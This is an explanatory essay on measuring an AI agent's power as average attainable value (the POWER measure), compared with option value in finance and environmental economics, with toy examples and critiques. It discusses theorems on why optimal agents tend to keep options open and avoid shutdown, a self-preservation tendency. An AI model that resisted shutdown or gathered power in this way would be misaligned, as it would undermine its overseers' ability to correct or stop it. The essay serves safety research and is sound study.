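# Measuring an AI agent's power as the value of the options it holds open

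## Background on agents, goals and options

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. One proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing harm, is to measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, at a wide range of goals it might have. An agent with money, working hardware and many options could do well at most of these goals, while a switched-off agent could do well at very few.

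Economists have priced something similar for decades. A firm that holds a patent or a piece of empty land has a choice it can make later, and that choice is worth money even before the firm makes it. Economists' terms for this include "option value" and "real option". The idea resembles an agent's power, though the exact relationship is harder to state. The firm is usually unsure about a price, whereas the uncertainty about an agent is over its goals.

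### Options on shares and on projects

In finance, an option is a contract that gives its buyer "the right, but not the obligation" to make a trade by some deadline, at a price the two sides fix in advance (*option* entry in Moneysmart, the Australian government's guide to personal finance). A call option gives the right to buy, and a put option gives the right to sell.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives an example in its *Investor Bulletin* on options. A share in a company called ABC trades at $68 on 1 December. An investor pays a premium of $2.20 a share for a December call, which lets her buy shares at $70 (the strike price) on or before the third Friday of the month (the expiry). One contract covers 100 shares, so she pays $220, which she cannot get back.

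Two weeks later the share stands at $80. If she exercises the option, she buys 100 shares for $7,000, sells them for $8,000 and ends up $780 ahead. If she waits and the share falls to $65 by expiry, she has no reason to pay $70 for it, so she lets the option lapse and loses her $220. She would lose the same $220 if the share fell to $10. Per share, the option pays the share price minus $70 or zero, whichever is larger, and she breaks even at $72.20.

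Uncertainty helps the holder because her payoff is lopsided. She gains more if the share price rises further, but doesn't lose more if it falls further. This is also why buyers will pay a little extra for an option that still has days left to run. In the bulletin, the option sells for $10.20 when the share is at $80, which is 20 cents more than she would make per share by exercising it immediately.

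A real option is the same sort of right held over a project. For example, a firm may build, expand or close a plant but does not have to. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent, so a dollar received next year is worth 1/1.1 dollars today.

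If the firm builds now, it expects sales worth $1,100 in today's money, or $300 after the cost of the factory. Under the rule that business schools teach, it should build. But if the firm waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth $1,650 and the firm will clear $850. If the price falls, the factory would be worth $550, so the firm won't build. Waiting is therefore worth half of $850, discounted by one year, which is $386. That is $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

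Pindyck traces the $86 to two conditions. First, the firm must be able to invest later, since a firm that had to choose between today and never would build today. Second, the investment must be hard to undo. A steel plant can only make steel, so its resale price drops when demand for steel drops. An action is irreversible, in the sense that matters for options, if some earlier options cannot be recovered afterward without an unacceptable sacrifice. Even when both conditions hold, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of seeing the new price. Economists have several names for differences of this kind, including quasi-option value, but the names do not all refer to the same difference.

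Pindyck also derives the $386 with the method traders use. He combines the opportunity to invest with a short sale of 8.5 widgets, so that the total value is the same whether the price rises or falls, and then prices the package as a riskless asset. This works only if there is a market in widgets, or in something whose price moves exactly as theirs does. Comparing the two plans directly requires only probabilities and payoffs. Pindyck describes that comparison as essentially dynamic programming, which researchers also use to work out what an artificial agent can achieve.

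### A small Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP).

For example, a delivery robot might work in a building where every door locks behind it. The robot starts at a junction with two doors, one to a closet and one to a hall. The hall has doors to a workshop and a garage. The closet, workshop and garage have no way out, so the robot stays in whichever one it enters.

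The five places are the *states* of the process, and the doors are the *actions*. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state for every state and action. In this building every transition is certain, but some would not be if a door sometimes stuck. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the robot's earlier route makes no difference. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The robot has a choice of two doors at the junction and two in the hall, so there are four policies.

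So far the robot has no goal. A *reward function* supplies one by giving each state a number. Say the robot earns one point for every time step it spends in the workshop and nothing anywhere else. A *discount rate* γ (often called the discount factor), set between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. In *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), a technical work on control and learning, the standard γ is close to 1 and favours reward that comes sooner. With γ at 0.9, a point one step away is worth 0.9 points now, which is nearly the same discount that Pindyck's interest rate applies to a dollar due in a year.

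The *optimal value* of a state is the most discounted reward that the agent can expect from there, under the best policy for the reward function in question. Attainable value is a plainer name for the same quantity. In the workshop it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which sums to 10. The hall is one step away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the junction's is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The general rule behind this working backwards is

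V(s) = R(s) + γ × max E[V(s′)]

where R(s) is the reward in state s, s′ is the next state, E is an average over chance, and the maximum runs over the available actions. The rule copes with chance as well. If the workshop door stuck one time in five and left the robot in the hall to try again, the hall's value V would satisfy V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives about 8.78 instead of 9.

The robot could have other goals in the same building. With γ at 0.9 and all doors working, the attainable values are as follows.

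| State | Reward in the workshop | Reward in the garage | Reward in the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Hall | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Workshop | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Garage | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Closet | 0 | 0 | 10 |

From the junction, a robot still has a chance of achieving each of the three goals, though for each goal some other position is better. If it steps into the hall, it becomes slightly better placed for two of the goals but can never achieve the third.

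An agent's actions can range from low-level control to major decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the examples of setting the voltage in a robot arm's motor and deciding whether to go to graduate school.

### Power to act and power over people

Philosophers disagree about what power is. On the dispositional view, it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because handcuffs make most goals harder to pursue. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies this view to Markov decision processes. Attainable value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal, so averaging it over many goals is a natural way to measure the agent's power. The paper's measure, POWER,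 is a normalised version of that average.

"Dispositional" means that power lies in what an agent could do, even if it never does it. A rich recluse who never spends a penny still has power. The political theorist Steven Lukes calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). Thomas Hobbes held a similar view in 1651, when he defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good.

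A rival tradition defines power as a relation between people. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, points out that in 1640 Hobbes had treated one man's power as its excess over another's, reasoning that equal and opposed powers cancel out. Abizadeh argues that the power to bring about outcomes is the basic notion, and he defines social power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some people and despite the resistance of others. The philosopher Hanna Pitkin, among others, thinks that "power to" and "power over" are different meanings of one word and that merging them is a mistake.

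The dispute matters for AI because people worry mostly about power over people, while attainable value measures power to achieve things. The robot is alone in its building, but if its owner were there too, its ability to lock her in the closet would count towards its power only to the extent that locking her up helped with some goal on the list. An agent can also gain power to achieve things at nobody's expense, for instance by learning to open a stuck door. A measure based on attainable value will therefore leave out some of what people fear and include some changes that nobody minds.

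The word "power" is also ambiguous about whose goals count. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that, in ordinary speech, power can mean the ability to bring about what you want. In that sense, a robot whose only goal is to sit in a closet is most powerful when it is locked in one. But a researcher who wants to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals needs a notion of power that doesn't depend on them, so Tarsney takes power to mean the ability to influence a wide range of outcomes.

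### Why safety researchers want a number

One reason to measure an agent's power is to test a prediction. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued that certain things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents of many kinds will probably pursue them. This is the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. The standard example is staying in operation, since a machine that is switched off cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips. Other examples are resources, information and open options. The thesis does not assume that the agent wishes to dominate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with a system that manages a company's supply chain, for which gathering resources and keeping options open would be effective ways to do the job.

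The toy building illustrates the argument on a small scale. An observer who knows that the robot has one of the three goals, but not which, should expect it to leave the junction for the hall, because two of the three goals are best served that way. This prediction depends on the list of goals. If the list included a few more goals that reward the closet, the observer should expect the robot to go there instead.

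Critics had attributed the fear of power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human motives into things that lack them. Turner and colleagues wanted to settle the matter with proofs, which required a definition of power. They show that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most reward functions. They make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale.

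Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His objection concerns what can be inferred from a measurement of power, not the measurement itself. A high average of attainable values shows that a position would be useful for many goals, but whether a particular agent will pursue that position depends on everything else the agent cares about, including whether it objects to the means of getting there. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis,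 finds "at least an element of truth" in it but expects it to have limited use for prediction, because without knowledge of an agent's goals its options cannot always be ranked by power.

The other reason to measure an agent's power is to limit it. Designers rarely manage to write a reward function that covers everything they care about. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. A factory robot with a faulty reward function might break expensive equipment, and correcting the function would not repair the equipment. Turner proposes subtracting from the agent's reward a term that depends on how much its actions change its ability to achieve other goals. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay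 able to pursue the right one, once its designers have identified it. The term can discourage gains in ability as well as losses, so it can also serve as a penalty on power.

Anyone who designs such a penalty is in effect assigning a value to options, which raises three questions. Is average attainable value an option value in the economists' sense, or does it only resemble one? What do volatility, irreversibility and learning, which economists have studied at length, imply for a penalty that discourages an agent from gaining power? And where does the valuation fail because the set of possible goals has no natural boundary or weighting? Pindyck's widget has two possible prices next year with known probabilities, whereas the five rooms in the robot's building don't determine which reward functions belong in the table or how much weight each should get.

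## Power as average attainable value

The measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER depends on a *goal distribution*, which assigns a probability to each reward function the agent might have. Whoever uses the measure has to choose this distribution, and so decides which goals count. Given a goal distribution and a discount rate, every state of a Markov decision process has a definite POWER. The construction starts with the agent's options, described without reference to any goal.

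### Options as visit distributions

A policy determines how much time the robot will spend in each room. Turner and colleagues summarise this in a *visit distribution*, which lists the expected number of time steps the agent will spend in each state, with later steps discounted at rate γ. With γ at 0.9, a robot at the junction can choose from three visit distributions.

| Route | Junction | Hall | Workshop | Garage | Closet |
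|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the closet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| To the workshop | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| To the garage | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

The building allows four policies but only three visit distributions from the junction, because a robot that enters the closet never uses its plan for the hall. Each row adds up to 10, because the total discounted time is 1/(1 − γ) for any policy in any environment. An agent's options therefore differ only in how they divide that time among states.

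To value a route for a particular goal, multiply the time in each state by the reward there and add up. If the workshop pays one point a step, the workshop route is worth 8.1 and the other two are worth nothing. Attainable value is the best total on offer:

V(s) = max f · r

where r lists the rewards, f runs over the visit distributions available from state s, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding. This gives the same numbers as working backwards from the goal. The advantage is that the set of visit distributions depends on the doors and the discount rate but not on the rewards, so it can serve as a formal description of the agent's options.

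Some of these options can be left out without changing the attainable value, whatever the goal. If the robot can stay in either of two adjoining rooms, it can also walk back and forth between them forever, but that is never strictly better than staying in the room with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution *dominated*.

### Two corrections to the average

The first attempt to measure power uses the average attainable value of a state over the goal distribution. Suppose the robot's goal is equally likely to be the workshop, the garage or the closet. The average is then 8.4 at the junction, 6 in the hall and 3.33 in each of the three rooms without an exit.

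Turner and colleagues find two faults with this average. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the total amount of discounted time does. Their definition corrects both:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the goal distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the present step. That leaves γ/(1 − γ) units of discounted time, which is 9 of the original 10 when γ is 0.9, and the fraction in front divides by exactly this amount. POWER is therefore a reward per time step. It is what the agent could secure from the next step onward, averaged over its possible goals, if it pursued each goal perfectly.

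In the robot's building, the junction has a POWER of 8.4/9, or 0.93, and the hall has 6/9, or 0.67. In the workshop, the reward for the current step averages 1/3, so POWER is (3.33 − 0.33)/9, or 0.33. The garage and the closet also have a POWER of 0.33.

One action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. Because the definition compares actions with each other, an action can seek more POWER than the alternative and still leave the agent with less than it has now. Entering the hall seeks more POWER than entering the closet, although both moves leave the robot with less than it had at the junction. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), an informal companion to the paper, Turner asks whether a clown gains power by stealing millions of dollars and burning the money. He replies that the question is badly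 posed, because stealing the money seeks POWER and burning it gives that POWER up.

### Independent uniform rewards

For their main example, Turner and colleagues use a goal distribution with much less structure. The reward in each state is a separate random draw, uniform between 0 and 1.

An agent in a terminal state, which has no exit, receives the same reward forever. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, that reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2 at any discount rate. An agent that can stay where it is, or move to an adjacent state and stay there, will pick the better of the two states. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so this state's POWER is 2/3. The extra 1/6 is an option premium, the gain from choosing after learning the rewards instead of before. The largest of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so each additional option adds less than the one before.

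Between these cases lies a state A where the agent can stay, next to a state B where it cannot. An agent that steps into B has to return to A on the following step. If B pays more than A, the best policy is to alternate. From the next step onward, B then takes up a share 1/(1 + γ) of the agent's discounted time and A takes up the remaining γ/(1 + γ). An agent that prefers to stay in A earns A's reward during both shares. So the share γ/(1 + γ) always earns A's reward, which averages 1/2, and the share 1/(1 + γ) earns the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. Adding these gives

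POWER(A) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

With γ at 0.9, this is 0.588. As γ approaches 0, it rises to 2/3, because almost nothing matters except the next step, and the agent can spend that step in either state. As γ approaches 1, it falls to 7/12, or about 0.583.

Greater patience can also increase an agent's POWER. In an example from Turner's essay, an agent can eat candy, or wait and then either have chocolate or hug a friend. The robot's building has the same layout, with the closet as the candy and the hall as the wait. If γ is close to 0, the value the robot can attain from the junction depends almost entirely on the next room, so its POWER is about 2/3, the average of the better of two reward draws. If γ is close to 1, that value depends almost entirely on which of three possible rooms it ends up in, so its POWER is about 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. With γ at 0.9, its POWER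 is 0.734. Turner also describes two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other where they live next year. The first gains POWER when γ is low, and the second when it is high.

An agent can do no better than collect the highest reward in the environment at every step, so POWER cannot exceed the average of that highest reward over the goal distribution. With uniform rewards in the robot's five rooms, this upper bound is 5/6. An agent would reach the bound if it could get to any room in one step with certainty and stay there.

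Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER changes little when a move is reversible. If rewards lie between b and c, and an agent can go from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). An agent in the worse state can spend one step moving to the better one and then continue from there. That step carries a fraction 1 − γ of the total weight given to rewards over time, and the agent can lose at most c − b during it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 0.1. In the robot's building, POWER drops from 0.67 in the hall to 0.5 in the workshop, which is possible only because the door locks. For a very patient agent, a move it can undo in one step hardly affects POWER, so large losses have to come from moves that are harder to reverse. Irreversibility thus matters to POWER much as it did to the value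 of waiting in Pindyck's factory example, although it is not an explicit part of the definition.

### What "most" means

All these rankings depend on the goal distribution. If the robot's only possible goal is the closet, the closet has a POWER of 1 and the hall has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues used counting to identify a sense in which the hall still offers more.

The *orbit* of a goal distribution is the set of distinct distributions that can result from reshuffling which states receive which rewards. One state has at least as much POWER as another *for most goal distributions* if, in every orbit, at least as many members give the first state strictly more POWER as give it strictly less. For instance, the orbit of the closet-only goal has five members, one for each room that could hold the reward. The hall has more POWER than the closet in two of them, where the reward is in the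 workshop or the garage, and less in one, where it is in the closet. The two rooms have equal POWER when the reward is in the junction, which the robot cannot get back to, or in the hall, where it cannot stay.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, dying is best in two of the six possible orders. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit turns each of these two orders into one that favours survival.

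This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because it ignores ties and an even split satisfies it. It also compares only two states at a time. A terminal state may have less POWER than a second state for most goal distributions, and the second may have less than a third, without the whole ranking holding for most distributions. If rewards are independent draws from a single distribution, as in the uniform example, reshuffling them leaves the goal distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and the result is an ordinary inequality.

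### When keeping options open pays

The central result about POWER compares two states, s and t, where the options at s contain a relabelled *copy* of the options at t. This means that some set of swaps between pairs of states turns every undominated visit distribution from t into one available from s. Turner and colleagues prove that s then has at least as much POWER as t for most goal distributions, at every discount rate γ. If s also has an undominated option left over, it is false that t has at least as much POWER as s for most goal distributions, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

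The proof pairs each goal distribution that gives t more POWER than s with one that favours s. The second is the first with the same swaps applied to its rewards, so whatever made t attractive is now available from s. Different distributions always have different swapped versions, so the distributions favouring t cannot outnumber those favouring s.

A second version of the result applies to an agent at a fork, where it chooses between an action with more options and an action with fewer. The options after the richer action must contain a copy of the options after the poorer one. Two further conditions lead to two separate conclusions:

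- If the poorer action never leads back to the fork, then the richer action seeks at least as much POWER for most goal distributions.
- If the agent cannot get into either branch except by taking one of these two actions (or an equivalent one), then the richer action is at least as likely to be optimal for most goal distributions.

The robot's building does not meet the theorem's requirement of a copy, even though one door leads to two rooms and the other leads to only one. The robot must spend a step in the hall before reaching the workshop, but it reaches the closet immediately, so swapping labels cannot turn the closet route into the workshop route.

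A small calculation shows that this matters. Suppose one room has a reward of −1, another −0.05, and the other three 0, with γ at 0.9. Of the 20 ways to place the two penalties, going to the closet is strictly better in 9, entering the hall is strictly better in 7, and 4 are ties. The hall is often the worse choice because the robot incurs any penalty there on its way to the rooms beyond. The theorem applies once the closet has a lobby that the robot must pass through in one step. There are then 30 ways to place the penalties, and the hall is better in 16 and the lobby in 10.

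Another theorem by Turner and colleagues avoids this difficulty by considering only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Only the states such an agent keeps revisiting matter, so a penalty on the way makes no difference. If one set of long-run patterns of visits contains a copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the agent's remaining options, the agent will tend to end up in the larger set. The original building meets this condition. With the same two penalties, a robot that maximises average reward strictly prefers the hall in 8 of the 20 cases and the closet in 2.

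This result applies to shutdown because modellers often represent a switched-off agent as a single terminal state with one long-run pattern, whereas an agent that keeps running may have thousands. Turner's essay gives a smaller case from tic-tac-toe, with uniform rewards over final positions and a patient player. In one position, every move but one ends the game, and the remaining move leaves five possible endings. That move has a 50 per cent chance of being optimal, against 10 per cent for each of the others. The result concerns where agents end up, not how they get there. A robot may well pass through a particular spot in a room, though it will tend not to stay there forever. An agent cannot pass through a terminal state, so agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

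The theorems leave many comparisons between states open, because two states can easily have sets of options where neither contains a copy of the other. Tarsney thinks these gaps limit what can be predicted, but expects the results to be more informative about agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about any real agent by counting reshufflings. Thorstad imagines an agent that assigns shutdown a value of 3 and everything else at most 2, so it shuts itself down. If the 3 were swapped with the value of a state in another room, the agent would go there instead, but it acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He suggests that the best case for the count is that training produced such an agent by luck, and that slightly different training could easily have produced one with reshuffled values. This argument requires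 the reshuffled goals to be realistic alternatives. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad's other example is harder to answer. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. With uniformly distributed rewards and 99 states to choose from, Dreamland's POWER would be 0.99. If that is absurd, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then representing shutdown as one state is not much evidence that agents will avoid it. The example shows that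 the conclusion depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and on allowing each state its own reward, though the mathematics is still correct.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in a review of Turner's essay. In a plain Markov decision process, the state of the world is not divided into parts, which makes it hard to discuss resources, agents competing for them, or an agent that controls only part of the world. In a real-time strategy game, by contrast, it is easy to see why players compete for a few resources, since these determine what they can build later. Wentworth thought the notion of power was basically right but wanted a model that would explain which features of an environment produce it. Turner agreed. In 2023 Turner added a note to the essay calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".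 He objected that the essay treats a reward function as the trained agent's goal. In practice, reward is a signal that modifies a network during training, and the network need not end up trying to maximise it.

### Seeking POWER can be a detour

An optimal agent does not necessarily seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of what optimal agents can achieve. In the robot's building, for example, with penalties of −1 and −0.05, the hall has more POWER than the closet in 8 of the 20 cases and less in 2, because POWER leaves out the reward of the state itself. Yet going to the closet is optimal more often.

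Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which the action that leads to less POWER is twice as likely to be optimal. With independent uniform rewards and γ at its limit of 1, that action leads to a POWER of 2/3 and the other to 3/4. A building with five rooms produces these numbers. The robot starts in a foyer with one door to a lounge (POWER 3/4) and another to a corridor (POWER 2/3). It can stay in the lounge or go on to the corridor. The corridor leads to two offices, and the robot can stay in either office but not in the corridor.

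From the lounge, the robot can settle in the lounge or either of the two offices, and the highest of those three rewards averages 3/4. From the corridor, it can settle only in an office, and the higher of those two rewards averages 2/3. Entering the lounge therefore seeks more POWER. But entering the lounge is optimal only when the lounge has the highest of the three rewards, which happens with probability 1/3. Otherwise one of the offices is best, and reaching it through the lounge would waste a step, so the corridor is optimal with probability 2/3.

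POWER reflects how much an agent can get, while the probability of being optimal reflects only how often an action is the best choice. Turner illustrated the difference on the podcast AXRP with a device that can teleport you anywhere on Earth except one location. Spending a moment upgrading the device to include that location would increase your power slightly, but for nearly every destination you would do better to leave immediately.

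In this case both routes lead to the corridor, so the agent neither loses nor gains access to the offices by entering the lounge. At a real fork, by contrast, each action leads to a set of outcomes that the other rules out. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for agents that maximise average reward, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal. Turner and colleagues think that such forks are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. In practice, an agent will tend to keep options it would otherwise lose for good, but this does not imply that it will collect as many options as it can.

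### Agents that cannot find the best policy

The results so far concern agents that act optimally, which real systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency towards larger sets of outcomes does not require optimality, only that the decision procedure be *retargetable*. Roughly, this means that if some setting of its parameters leads to an outcome in the smaller set, permuting the parameters leads to one in the larger set. In the Pac-Man example, a procedure that maximises utility is retargetable, and so is one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, but one that always chooses death is not. If there are n suitable permutations whose results never coincide, then in every orbit the settings that favour the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to one. This answers a question raised in the earlier paper about whether more symmetries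 would mean a stronger tendency.

POWER still assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, so it can badly overstate what an agent can do. For example, one policy open to you is to buy the winning lottery ticket. POWER therefore counts the jackpot as attainable, even though nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment that has an astronomical number of actions. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one terminal state, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. POWER is greater on the right, which has three possible outcomes instead of two. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, it is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent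 that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two actions on the right that lead to the first two states. For this agent, the right effectively has one outcome and is worth 1/2, so the agent is better off on the left.

Their remedy is to add a description of the agent's competence. Let *pol* be a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which Turner and colleagues describe informally as the best one the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER replaces the attainable value in the definition with the value of that policy:

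POWER_pol(s) = E[(1 − γ) × V_pol(s′)]

where s′ is the state that the agent's policy takes it to next, and the average covers both chance and the goal distribution. If *pol* always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the agent's power at the starting state rises as it learns. An agent that knows nothing acts at random whatever its goal, so it can expect 1/2. Once it can find everything except the two special actions, it can choose among three terminal states and gets 3/4. If it solves the environment completely, it can choose among five and gets 5/6. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense by learning more about the same environment, as well as by moving to a better position. The two can conflict, since a half-trained agent gains power by going left, whereas a fully informed one would go right.

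With this refinement, the measure no longer depends only on the environment, the goals and the discount rate. Applying it also requires knowing what the agent would do for goals it is not pursuing, which is difficult to observe. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) makes the same allowance for competence in its proposed measure of people's power, which is meant for an AI system to use. The measure estimates the probability that a person would achieve each goal she might have, given how she and others would be likely to behave, with perfect rationality as a special case. A person who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals she picks has three bits of power, the base-2 logarithm of eight. Adding a goal she is very unlikely to achieve, such as winning the lottery jackpot, would barely raise that figure.

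## Three option values in economics

An agent that learns its goal before it chooses will do better, on average, than one that has to choose first. Economists began to study this kind of gain in the 1970s, in work on land use. A government can dam a valley now, or leave it wild for a few years and then decide. Flooding the valley would permanently destroy what lives there. The government does not yet know how much the wild valley is worth, but expects to learn more.

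Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that the usual cost–benefit calculation is biased towards development. In that calculation, economists replace every uncertain future benefit with its expected value and recommend the project if the total is positive. This leaves out the possibility of deciding later with better information.

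### The valley problem

The uncertainty can involve large sums. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe a wild grass found in a remote mountain area of Mexico that was due for development. The grass is a perennial relative of corn, which farmers have to replant every year. They estimate that a successful hybrid of the two could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and soil preparation, though they call the figure highly conjectural.

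Suppose, for example, that developing a valley earns 10 at once. In a second period it either earns another 60 or loses 40, with equal probability, depending on what the wild valley turns out to be worth. All amounts are present values, net of the benefits of preservation, so leaving the valley wild counts as 0. A planner who waits can still develop the valley in the second period for the same 60 or −40, but she gives up the first 10.

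If she develops now, her expected net benefit is 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 40, or 20, which is positive, so under the usual rule she would go ahead. But if she waits until she knows which payoff she faces, she will develop only in the good case, so waiting is worth ½ × 60, or 30. By waiting, she gives up a guaranteed 10 to avoid an even chance of losing 40.

As with Pindyck's factory, this result depends on the action being irreversible. If the planner could restore the valley for free in the second period, she could take the 10 now and undo the project in the bad case, for an expected 40. The result also depends on her learning something that could change her decision. If no news arrived, she would face the same odds in the second period, and waiting would be worth only 10. If the later payoff were either 60 or 10, she would develop the valley in both cases, so she would gain nothing by waiting.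 Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds the same in a more general model of resource use, where the prospect of learning favours caution only if some possible news would justify development and some would count against it.

An irreversible project can still be the right choice. If developing the valley earned 25 at once instead of 10, acting now would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth only 30. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

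The planner in the example learns by waiting. In other cases, a planner can learn only by developing. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the California coast. If the planner could learn the valley's payoff only by developing it, waiting would teach her nothing, and she should develop now because that is worth 20 and waiting is worth 10. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this kind of learning strengthens the case for some development. But they doubt that it is typical of environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is about what preservation is worth. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a valley's plants without anyone building a dam. Even when learning requires development, a small amount may be enough.

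### Traeger's decomposition

In the valley, waiting is worth 10 more than developing, but the value of the option to wait can be measured in several ways. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes these measures by what the planner takes into account when she makes her first decision. The journal version is *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014).

He writes 1 for developing the valley now and 0 for leaving it alone in the first period. The superscript l means the planner can decide again in the second period and expects to have learned the payoff by then. The superscript p means she can postpone the decision but expects no new information, and n means she chooses between developing now and never developing. The numbers above give the following present values.

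| What the planner takes into account | Develop now | Leave the valley for now |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing, with learning | Vˡ(1) = 20 | Vˡ(0) = 30 |
| Postponing, without learning | Vᵖ(1) = 20 | Vᵖ(0) = 10 |
| Now or never | Vⁿ(1) = 20 | Vⁿ(0) = 0 |

The column for developing now has the same number in every row because developing now leaves nothing to decide later. The numbers in the other column differ because the planner's second-period decision works differently in each row. With learning, she picks the better action in each case and then averages the payoffs, which gives ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30. Without learning, she has to choose based on the average payoff from developing later, which is 10, so she would develop. Under now or never, she can't develop the valley later if she leaves it alone in the first period.

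Traeger defines four quantities from this table.

- **Net present value** (NPV) is Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0), the expected gain from developing now compared with never developing. Here it is 20 − 0 = 20.
- **Quasi-option value** (QOV) is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the value of expected learning, given that the planner postpones. Here it is 30 − 10 = 20.
- **Simple option value** (SOV) is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the value of being able to act later rather than never, without new information. Here it is 10 − 0 = 10.
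- **Dixit–Pindyck option value** (DPOV) is max{Vˡ(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{Vⁿ(1), Vⁿ(0)}. It is the value of choosing between now and later with learning, minus the value of choosing between now and never. Here it is 30 − 20 = 10.

None of the three option values can be negative, because free information or a free extra choice can't make a rational planner worse off. For quasi-option value, this follows from Jensen's inequality. Picking the better action in each case and then averaging the payoffs gives at least as much as averaging first and then picking.

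The decision rule follows in two steps. A planner who expects to learn should act now only if Vˡ(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). The amount by which waiting beats acting can be written as

Vˡ(0) − Vˡ(1) = [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] + [Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)] − [Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0)]

because the intermediate terms cancel and Vⁿ(1) equals Vˡ(1). The brackets are QOV, SOV and NPV, so the planner should act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

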